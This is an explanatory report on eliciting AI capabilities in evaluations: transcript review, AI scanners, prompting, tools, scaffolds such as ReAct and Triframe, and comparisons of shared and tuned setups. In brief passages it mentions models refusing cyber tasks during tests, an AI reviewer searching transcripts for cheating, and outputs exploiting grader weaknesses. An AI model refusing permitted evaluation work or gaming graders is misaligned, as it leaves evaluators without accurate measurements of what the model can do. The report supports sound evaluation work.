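Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. Each time a model didn't call one, the scaffold sent a reminder to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the record the model had to read. Two reasoning models hardly used their extended reasoning, although AISI had set it to "high". Another model submitted refusals as answers in at least 30% of its attempts, so its pass rate didn't show whether it could have solved those tasks.

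The study didn't establish how much these problems lowered the scores. AISI reported no reruns with the problems fixed, and it said it couldn't tell from its data which ones different prompts or a different scaffold would fix. Reading transcripts can suggest what to change, but evaluators have to make the change and rerun the tasks to see whether it helps.

When there are too many transcripts to read, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for the informative ones. These include runs that hit a limit, tasks the model solves only some of the time, easy tasks it fails despite solving harder ones, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. A reader can read some transcripts in full and look only at the start and end of others, or at the five turns before and after an important event.

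Such a sample helps evaluators find faults but is poor for estimating how common they are, because the reader picked unusual runs on purpose. To estimate frequency, evaluators need a random sample. If they read 60 randomly chosen transcripts and find no broken tools, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the transcripts contain one, assuming they would notice it. AISI acknowledged that its own reading had no sampling procedure of this sort and no fixed rules for what readers should record.

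### Using AI models to help with the reading

Simple software can find standard error messages such as "command not found" in any number of transcripts, but it is less reliable when the evidence is in the model's own words. Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores when they ran Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. They read some of the transcripts and noticed refusals, but a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many of them because models phrased their refusals in so many different ways. They then had a second AI model read the transcripts and sort them into four categories.

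Evaluators call a program of this kind a scanner. CAISI wrote in December 2025 that it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it used AI reviewers to look for cheating. It later contributed its methods to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. That guide uses Inspect Scout, a free tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs for searching transcripts and running scanners. In autumn 2026, AISI released Transect, another free tool, which it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

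AI scanners are fairly cheap compared with human readers. In its 2025 study, AISI had GPT-4.1 check one message at a time for a single statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. AISI found this more reliable than giving the scanner whole transcripts. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100 per statement, but the actual cost would probably be lower because many were shorter.

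In the Cybench example, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of judging the transcript. Dubois and colleagues also warn that scanners report things that clearly aren't in the transcript, struggle with long transcripts, and may favour the outputs of models similar to themselves. They recommend having the scanner cite the lines it relies on and explain its reasons before it gives a label. It also helps to include an "other" category for unexpected failures.

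People then have to check the scanner against their own labels. AISI only spot-checked the scanner's results, and said a statistical check would have been better. NAAIMES recommends comparing the scanner with human labels on a representative sample. Dubois and colleagues add that the sample should include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, since anything it missed will be among those. If evaluators switch the scanner to a different model, they need to repeat the check.

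Suppose people label 200 failed transcripts and find a broken tool in 40 of them. The scanner flags 50 of the 200, and 30 of those contain a broken tool. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30/50 = 60%. Its recall, the share of transcripts with a broken tool that it flags, is 30/40 = 75%.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the team does with the flags. If it repairs the tool and reruns all 50 tasks, the 20 false alarms mostly just waste some computing, though a few of those runs may succeed by luck. If it counts all 50 as successes, it credits the model with 20 tasks on which no tool was broken. Either way, the ten tasks with broken tools that the scanner missed still count as failures unless a person finds them.

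## What prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts add

Once evaluators know why a model failed, they have to choose a fix. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes the fewest resources, and training the model further takes the most. It makes sense to try the simpler fixes first, since an elaborate scaffold won't help much if the model has misinterpreted the task.

### Instructions and worked examples

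A clearer instruction helps when the model has the ability but the prompt doesn't specify what the evaluators want. If a scoring script expects exact fractions, a model that answers 0.33 instead of 1/3 gets no credit until somebody tells it to give exact values. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe prompting as a matter of how to ask. Prompting can clarify the task or specify the answer's format, but it can't supply missing knowledge or keep track of a long series of actions.

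Evaluators can also put a few solved tasks in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. This is especially useful for a base model, which has been through the main training run but hasn't learned to follow instructions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that UK AISI takes its examples from a training set kept separate from the test questions, because otherwise anyone could reach 100% by putting the right answer in the prompt. Worked examples take a little time to write, and the model has to process them again on every request.

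New instructions can also lower a score without making the answers worse. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested prompts on HotpotQA, where a model answers each question from ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant. The scorer compares the words in the answer with those in a reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

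P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, France", P is 1/2, R is 1 and the score is 0.67, although the answer is right. After SkillOpt, an optimisation program, added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, one model's average score fell by 6.2 points, which Giummarra and colleagues attribute to the longer answers.

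### Prompts that ask for steps or a plan

Some models fail because they answer before working through the problem. Chain-of-thought prompting originally relied on users writing worked examples that showed the steps as well as the answer. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding just the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised scores on many benchmarks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this generic sentence often helps less than a prompt someone writes for the specific task.

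Decomposition prompts ask the model to divide a problem into parts. In tree-of-thoughts, the model develops several partial solutions, evaluates them and backtracks when one fails. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) notes that such methods need complicated prompts or several model calls, so they take more resources than a one-sentence prompt.

A model can also stick too closely to its plan. In February 2026, METR described a run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, a coding scaffold whose prompts encourage to-do lists. The model wrote a four-step plan and noticed only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying a different approach.

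*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested whether a separate planning phase helps with tasks that include files to read. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Planning had a clear advantage in only one of ten combinations of model and difficulty level, and that advantage disappeared when the author excluded runs affected by a software fault. The evidence is weak because only 16 tasks included files. Two of the models also solved all the harder ones without a separate plan, so planning could not improve their scores on those.

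### Facts about the tools and the budget

A model may lack information about how its tools work, how many tokens it has left, or whether anyone is there to reply. METR adds messages about token usage when it runs Claude Code and OpenAI's scaffold Codex. GPT-5 still ended many of its Codex runs with a short report offering further help, although there was no user. One more sentence in the prompt might prevent this, and METR thinks that telling agents not to give up early could moderately improve their performance.

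These messages take almost no effort to add, but they make some results harder to interpret. In its 2024 study, METR didn't tell its agents their budgets, so it could later work out how they would have scored with fewer tokens by counting every run that hadn't finished within the smaller budget as a failure. An agent that is told its budget may pace itself differently, or rush to submit when few tokens remain. Evaluators who want its scores at several budgets should run it separately at each one.

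### Tools

Tools such as Python, a browser and a file editor let a model calculate, look things up and check its work.

How a tool works can matter as much as whether the model has it. According to Guo and colleagues, the SWE-agent project showed that redesigning the interface between agent and computer can substantially improve software repair with the same model. In 2024, METR found that a public version of the ReAct scaffold performed very poorly until METR replaced its command-line and Python tools with versions that could cut off long outputs and stop commands that took too long.

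Tools take time to build, because evaluators have to set up an environment where the model's commands can't do damage. Reading each tool result also uses tokens. Tools can also inflate scores. The answers to GAIA's validation tasks are public, so an agent with a browser might find an answer instead of working it out.

### Memory on long tasks

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the record of a long task may not fit. The simplest solution is to delete the oldest messages. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using a deliberately simple scaffold that always kept the instructions.

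Deletion needs no extra model call, but it may remove something important. If an agent finds a username at step 3 and needs it at step 60, it may have to search for it again. Compaction usually takes an extra model call, and the condensed record might also leave out the username. Evaluators can also tell the agent to write important facts in a file, but this only helps if the agent later reads the file.

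An agent may repeat itself in a transcript because it has lost a fact from memory or because it is reasoning badly, and the two are easy to confuse. Evaluators can check by restoring the missing fact and letting the agent continue from there. If it then finishes the task, the memory software probably caused the failure.

### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the model produces n answers and the scaffold picks one. This helps when the model succeeds at a task only some of the time. It takes roughly n times as much compute as producing one answer, plus the compute needed to choose.

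The gain from repeated attempts depends on how well the scaffold chooses among them. If a model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%. With a perfect checker, such as a complete set of software tests, the score would also be 94%. If another model chooses, and picks a right answer in only 60% of the cases where there is one, the score is about 57%. A majority vote needs no judge, but it tends to fail when the model makes one mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

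Evaluators sometimes use the answer key to pick the correct answer from several attempts. This model would then score 94% even if no user could tell which of its eight answers was right. Choosing this way is reasonable for most claims about hacking but not for open-ended scientific advice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically generate five answers to each question and average the grades. They accept that the best answer's grade may be more informative than the average for some risks, provided that the answer is better and doesn't just exploit weaknesses in the grader.

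A scaffold can also choose between actions during a task. METR's most elaborate agent in 2024 generated eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model picked one. The reward model was a version of the same AI model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The agent used about twice as many tokens per step, because the reward model also had to process everything.

### ReAct and Triframe

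METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two scaffolds. The simpler one is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the basic scaffold loop, in which the model reasons about what to do, takes one action, sees the result and repeats until it submits an answer or runs out of budget.

ReAct carries out every action that the model chooses, including a premature submission. Triframe, which METR originally developed for OpenAI's o1-preview, compares several options first:

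1. One instance of the model, the advisor, suggests a strategy.
2. Several other instances, the actors, each propose an action.
3. Several more, the raters, compare all the proposals.
4. The scaffold carries out the highest-rated action, adds the result to the record and starts again.

GPT-4o submitted "fence" without checking its hash, and no other instance of the model reviewed the submission. In Triframe, one actor might have proposed submitting the word and another might have proposed checking its hash first, and the raters might have scored the check higher.

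This comparison requires extra model calls, so a fixed token budget allows fewer actions. With one advisor, three actors and two raters, for example, each action takes six calls instead of one. The raters may also share the actors' mistakes, because they are instances of the same model. If the model wrongly classifies a password as impossible to guess, the raters will probably reject a good proposal to guess it.

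In the GAIA test, a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, loosely modelled on Triframe, recovered from errors better than ReAct. On the harder tasks, averaged across five models, 57% of its attempts with at least one tool error still ended in a correct answer, compared with 38% for ReAct. It made about 9 tool calls per attempt, while ReAct made 22. But ReAct had a different set of tools, so the structure may not explain the whole difference. The models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, partly to save money. A model that reasons at length before each action may need a rater less.

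More elaborate scaffolding doesn't always help. METR found no significant improvement when it replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5.

### Light fine-tuning

If a bad habit persists whatever the prompt, evaluators can fine-tune the model on examples of better behaviour. Apart from its use in uncovering hidden abilities, fine-tuning helps most with models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. It requires suitable examples, computing power and either the weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer. In 2024, METR had to rely on OpenAI's service, which could only train a model to imitate examples. METR thought full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results.

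Fine-tuning can mislead by teaching the skill that the evaluators want to measure. If they train a model on a thousand solved hacking puzzles and its score rises, they can't tell how much of the ability it already had. Training on other kinds of task that use the same tools and format is safer.

### Early estimates of the total gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compares techniques of this kind and introduces a unit called compute-equivalent gain. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* (Eli and Joel) describes it as the multiplier on training compute that would bring an equivalent improvement. If a browser raises a model's score as much as ten times as much training compute would, its gain is 10.

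UK AISI has since written that elicitation techniques can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues give the 2023 findings as 10 to 100 times for some techniques, including about 10 for one agent scaffold. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they come from techniques and models at least three years old. Evaluators also can't simply multiply the gains together. Two techniques each worth a factor of 5 may fix the same failures, in which case using both adds little.

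METR's 2024 study separated the developer's contribution from the evaluators'. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks from 12 families, including programming, web research and estimation:

| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, more tools and a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

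OpenAI's training after the base model added 25 or 26 points, depending on rounding. METR's own work added another 8, which wasn't statistically significant. The estimate for OpenAI's training may be too high because METR had spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. METR also tried only some of the available techniques and had limited access to the model, so 8 points may be an underestimate of what such work can add.

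Pimpale and colleagues found a much larger gap on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their own scaffold, which gave it a command line, Python and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. It solved 62.2% in another team's scaffold, the best on the public leaderboard known to use that model. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the leading scaffolds typically allow more computing and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The 29-point difference therefore combines the effects of several techniques, and we can't tell how much each one added.

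The gap between low and high elicitation on a benchmark also reflects how hard people have worked on it. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only 11 on the hacking test Cybench. They suspected that Cybench's gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into it. A small gap on a leaderboard may therefore only mean that few people have tried to raise the scores.

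### Hand-written prompts and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so telling them to think step by step may be redundant. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Meincke and colleagues, who found that such prompts help these models very little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that the prompts do harm, because the steps and format they require may conflict with how the model would otherwise reason.

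Giummarra and colleagues tested this on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They compared a one-line instruction with a hand-written prompt that followed standard practice and with the output of two optimisation programs, GEPA and SkillOpt. The tests were 500 HotpotQA questions, scored by F1, and 250 competition maths problems from MATH-500, scored by the share of correct answers.

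| Test and model | One line | Hand-written | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

The hand-written prompt made both models slightly worse on HotpotQA, and the drops were statistically significant. It seemed to help in maths, but DeepSeek's 2-point gain could easily be chance, and the evidence for Qwen's 4-point gain is modest.

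In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) found a larger effect. They asked four models to write algebra proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31% of the problems with a simple prompt and 53% with a longer one that asked for step-by-step thinking. The longer prompt made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini, which went from 50% to 47%. All the scores are multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 problems, and Sonnet solved about eight more of them with the longer prompt.

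The longer prompt also told the model which Lean files to import and which proof methods suit each kind of problem. That information may have helped Sonnet more than the request to think step by step. These results suggest that general advice on how to reason now adds little, while facts about the task can still add a lot. None of these studies covered long agent tasks, where a missing fact about a tool could waste hours of work.

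### Manual prompts and automated optimisation

GEPA searches for better prompts in a way that resembles human-led elicitation. It runs a prompt on a few training tasks, and a second AI model reads the transcripts and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least some of the tasks. At the end, it keeps the prompt with the highest validation score. *GEPA* (2025) reports better results than MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser, and better use of limited data than reinforcement learning.

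In tests by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA's prompts beat the hand-written prompt by 3.6 points in maths for both models. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from formatting, since the new prompt asked for exact values and explained how to write multiple-choice answers. GEPA brought no improvement on HotpotQA, where it returned the original one-line prompt for Qwen. The winning prompts were also long, and Qwen used 63% more tokens per successful maths answer, although it replied faster.

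Other results are mixed:

- *Reinforced Agent* (2026) started from hand-written prompts for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. GEPA improved accuracy by 1.5 points on one group of tasks and 2.8 on another, with prompts about 4.5 times as long.
- Pandey and colleagues optimised a prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2, which then solved every algebra problem. This was only about one problem better than the best hand-written prompt, which still did better on GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.
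- On a mixture of reasoning tasks, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA stayed close to the original model's performance and tended to memorise its training examples.

An optimiser that tries many prompts on the same tasks will also find some that look better by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this false gain as:

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of tasks, k is the number of prompts tried, and σ measures how much the change in score varies from task to task. When SkillOpt was used on maths with DeepSeek, it tried 20 changes on 50 tasks, and σ was 0.24. The formula gives a false gain of about 8 points even if none of the changes helped. The measured gain was 6 points, which shrank to 0.4 on the test tasks. The formula is rough because it treats the prompts as independent. A person who tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks can get a false gain in the same way.

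These studies are weaker evidence about human-led elicitation than they seem. Giummarra and colleagues, for example, used their hand-written prompt without revising it in response to the model's failures. GEPA got hundreds of scored attempts and help from Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. A fairer test would give a person the same transcripts and number of attempts as GEPA. Until somebody runs one, a sensible approach is to have people repair the tools and scoring, and then use an optimiser to improve the prompt's wording.

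### What subject experts contribute

Few people can tell that an answer about a failed laboratory experiment is wrong in only one detail, though most can see that an agent has tried to use a missing program.

In the open-ended tests that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe, experts, typically with PhDs, write guidance on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the team revises both questions and guidance over two or three rounds. An automated grader marks most answers. When the team tests a new AI system, experts typically grade 50 of its answers to each set of questions to check that the grader still works. The partially correct grade helps with elicitation because it shows where a model came close.

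For example, a question might ask why a routine biology experiment gave no result. The model lists the common causes but omits how the samples were stored, so a scoring script would mark the answer wrong. A biologist can see that the model understood the experiment and ask what happened to the samples beforehand. If the model then finds the cause, it had the knowledge but its first answer was incomplete. Likewise, a chemist might notice that a wrong result comes from a single unit error, and a security specialist might notice that an agent found the weakness but stopped one command too early.

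A good follow-up question can give away part of the answer. Asking about the samples, for example, shows the model where to look. A neutral question, such as whether anything else could explain the result, gives away much less, and evaluators can ask it after every answer, right or wrong. They can then report the first score, the score after the neutral question and the score after the expert's question. The third score would be misleading in a claim about novices, who wouldn't know what to ask.

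Experts are also needed for longer tests. AISI considers short questions good for measuring what a model knows, but not enough to show whether it would help a scientist. It therefore designed long-form tasks to assess whether the model can give helpful instructions. The best evidence comes from studies that measure how much better people do with the model's help, but these are slow and expensive.

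## One setup for all models or one tuned to each

Evaluators who test several models can give them all the same prompts, tools and scaffold, or adjust these to each model. A shared setup shows how the models compare under identical conditions, while a tuned setup comes closer to the best each model can do. Researchers disagree about how much the choice matters, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to about 48 percentage points.

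### How evaluators tune a setup to a model

Tuning often starts with the reasoning settings. Many recent models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. The effect can be so large that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models. An evaluator seeking the best performance would normally try the higher settings, then check the transcripts to see whether the model reasons more. AISI found two models that hardly reasoned more on "high".

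The evaluator may also need to change how the model calls its tools. A scaffold accepts commands in a particular format, and a model that learned a different format may write commands that the scaffold can't parse. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study behind METR's time horizons, shows an old OpenAI model ignoring the required format even after a reminder. Newer models generally use METR's tools without trouble, but they may still do better with tools they were trained to use. For example, METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's variant of GPT-5, uses the Codex scaffold much better than ordinary GPT-5 does.

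On long tasks, the scaffold has to condense or delete old messages. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction, which condenses them, and OpenAI warns that a scaffold without it would under-elicit certain models. Evaluators can write their own software for this or use the provider's, but it has to work with the model's other tools. In the tests for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the evaluation software removed old messages that contained web addresses. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages then returned an error because the address was no longer in the conversation, and this error ended 314 attempts by Anthropic's models.

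Prompts can also counter a model's known habits. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, but o1 did this in 2. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. GPT-4 would probably have benefited more from being told to try something new, and o1 from being told not to give up. The comparison is rough because o1 failed on harder tasks.

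METR noticed habits of this kind in newer models too. GPT-5 in Codex offered further help to a user who didn't exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code stuck to a poor plan. In another task, Opus 4.5 could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, it used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. An evaluator could warn each model about its own mistakes, but putting the same warnings in a shared prompt would mostly waste the other models' tokens.

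Developers already know many of these details. OpenAI gives outside evaluators specific guidance on how to elicit its models, which should save them some trial and error.

METR developed its Triframe scaffold to use with o1-preview. Both o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and acting as agents generally, so METR didn't run them in the basic scaffold it used for other models. METR now considers Triframe suited to reasoning models in general rather than to OpenAI's models in particular. A setup tuned to one model can therefore become part of a shared setup later, although it may still favour models that resemble the first one.

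### What each choice has going for it

When two models are tested in the same setup, any difference in their scores comes from the models or from chance. If each model had its own scaffold, a reader couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the scaffolds. A shared setup also takes less work, since the team builds and maintains one scaffold instead of one per model. Other researchers can also repeat the test on the next model.

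Using the same setup for all models matters most for tracking trends over time, because results are comparable only while the setup stays the same. In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software and changed some of the tasks, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

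METR also checked whether the new software had changed the results. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old version and 6.0 with the new one. On the new tasks, METR ran three models, including these two, and their horizons were nearly the same with both versions. The software's effect was small compared with that of METR's changes to the tasks, but it occurred even though METR was trying to measure the same thing with both versions.

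The argument for tuning is that a shared setup may hold back some models more than others. Without compaction, a model that reads and writes a lot may fill its context window halfway through a long attack, while a model that reads and writes less finishes without needing it. The first model then looks less dangerous than it is. People also rarely use a model inside an evaluator's scaffold. Claude Code users get Anthropic's prompts and tools along with the model, and an attacker can keep adjusting a scaffold until it suits the model they have.

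Tuning takes a lot of work, though. OpenAI says maximum elicitation would ideally use a separate scaffold for each task and system, but that this is currently impractical.

### How the choice of a shared setup can decide the winner

Imagine two models, A and B, and two reasonable setups, X and Y. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| | Setup X | Setup Y | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
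| Model A | 60 | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| Model B | 52 | 63 | 57.5 | 63 |

A team that uses setup X for both models reports that A leads by 8 points. A team that uses setup Y for both reports that B leads by 15. Both teams treated the models equally, and neither made a mistake. Looking for the better setup wouldn't have prevented the disagreement, because X and Y are almost equally good on average (56 and 55.5).

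Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, suggest dividing the variation in scores into three parts:

total variance = variance between models + variance between setups + interaction

The interaction is what remains after accounting for how good each model and each setup is on average. In the example, the average of all four scores is 55.75. If the effects of models and setups added up, A would score 54 + 56 − 55.75 = 54.25 in setup X. It actually scores 60, which is 5.75 points more, and the other three scores also differ from their predictions by 5.75 points. This interaction makes up about 91% of the total variance. The difference between the models makes up about 8%, and the difference between the setups less than 1%.

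If the evaluators tune the setup to each model, they run model A in setup X and model B in setup Y, and B wins by 63 to 60. This fairly compares the two best systems they could build. OpenAI asks evaluators to label it as a comparison of systems, because it no longer isolates the effect of the models.

The importance of this choice depends on how much the effect of a setup varies between models. If every model gained 10 points from moving from setup X to setup Y, testing them all in X would still rank them correctly, although every score would be too low.

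### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR has often heard the objection that its simple scaffolds must hold models back, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into theirs. In February 2026, it compared its ReAct and Triframe scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have each optimised their scaffold for their own models, while METR hadn't specifically optimised either of its scaffolds for any family of models.

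METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may well have been better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR had seen no major improvements in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max either.

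METR took some care not to put the developers' scaffolds at a disadvantage. It read transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and rescored runs where the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Because Claude Code might have needed more than the 8 million tokens allowed, METR also ran Opus 4.5 again with 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed.

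METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5, but these comparisons don't show that the choice of scaffold doesn't matter. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that the reverse is true for GPT-5. Each developer's scaffold was therefore probably compared with the better of METR's two, and might have looked better against the other one.

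The test could also have missed a moderate difference. METR's best estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both scaffolds alike, so the comparison between them is more precise than the estimate itself, but still not precise enough to rule out, say, a 20% improvement.

METR mentions another reason why the developers' scaffolds might not have shown an advantage. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it progresses, but in METR's tests the agents worked alone.

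### Large gaps on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports much larger differences. It tested five models with ReAct, with a scaffold that combines a planner, an actor and a rater, and with one in which the model writes a plan and then executes it. These are the percentages of correct answers on the harder of the two sets of questions, leaving out the attempts that ended because of the web-page error:

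| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus 4.7 has the widest gap, at 28 points. But ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Between those two, Opus's gap is only about 1 point, so most of the 28 points could come from the tools rather than from having a planner or a rater. Tools are part of a setup, so the result still shows that the choice of setup can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that Opus needs a more elaborate loop.

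The provider errors also make the 28-point gap less certain. They ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with the planner, actor and rater, but none with ReAct. If we count those 43 as failures, Opus solves 70% instead of 84%, and the gap falls to 14 points. This seems too harsh, since the model might have succeeded if the software had worked. But leaving them out may be too generous, because the errors came after the software had removed old messages, which suggests long attempts at difficult questions. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

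Reasoning mode was also off for all the models. Few users would choose that setting for hard questions, so the gaps may be smaller in normal use.

Some of the results hold despite these problems. With the same tools, Haiku scored 26 points higher with the planner, actor and rater than with a plan followed by execution, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Both differences are statistically significant, so this is a real case of the interaction in the invented example, where the setup that helps one model hurts another.

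Gemini and GPT-5.5 also ranked in a different order across scaffolds. GPT-5.5 led by 7 points with ReAct and by 3 with the planner, actor and rater, but Gemini led by 4 when the models planned before executing. Neither model had any provider errors, but their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true order may be the same in all three scaffolds.

The author had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. This was roughly true on the easier questions, where Haiku's gap was 25 points and Opus's was only 3. On the harder ones, the three Claude models had similar gaps of 22 to 28 points. Evaluators can't assume that this dependence will go away as models improve.

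### Other comparisons

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. The scaffold changed the share of tasks solved by 2 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and by 8 for MiniMax M2.5. The larger gap was only borderline significant. The exact gaps are also uncertain because the paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks for some combinations of model and scaffold. Token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose for both models.

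Zhang, Xu and colleagues collect larger gaps from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software-repair problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That difference is about twice the spread among the six leading models in SEAL, which were within 4.9 points of each other. These numbers deserve some caution because they come second-hand from a leaderboard run by a vendor, Morph.

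The largest gap Zhang, Xu and colleagues report is nearly 48 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The figure comes from the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which also shows gaps of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Terminal-Bench Pro | 48% | 50% | Vats and Golev |
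| MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench Pro | 38% | 46% | Vats and Golev |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.1% | 57.8% | Vats and Golev, from earlier work |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang, Xu and colleagues, from Morph |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% | 68% | Zhang, Xu and colleagues, from a public leaderboard |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% | 46% | Zhang, Xu and colleagues, from a public leaderboard |

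### Why the gaps differ so much

Some of these comparisons changed much more of the setup than others. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions and stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, so the scores don't reflect anything the scaffolds might have gained from better prompts or longer runs. The GAIA test changed the tools as well as the loop. The three gaps of 34 points or more on SWE-bench Verified Mini come from comparing SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for software repair, with a general-purpose one.

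The size of the gap between two setups also depends on how bad the worse one is. METR compared scaffolds that all worked well and found little difference. When GPT-5 solves 12% of its tasks in one scaffold and 46% in another, the most likely explanation is that something in the first scaffold didn't work for GPT-5. Someone reading the transcripts might find and fix the problem in an afternoon, and most of the gap could then disappear. Large gaps are therefore better evidence that a careless setup can ruin a result than that careful evaluators have to tune their setup to each model.

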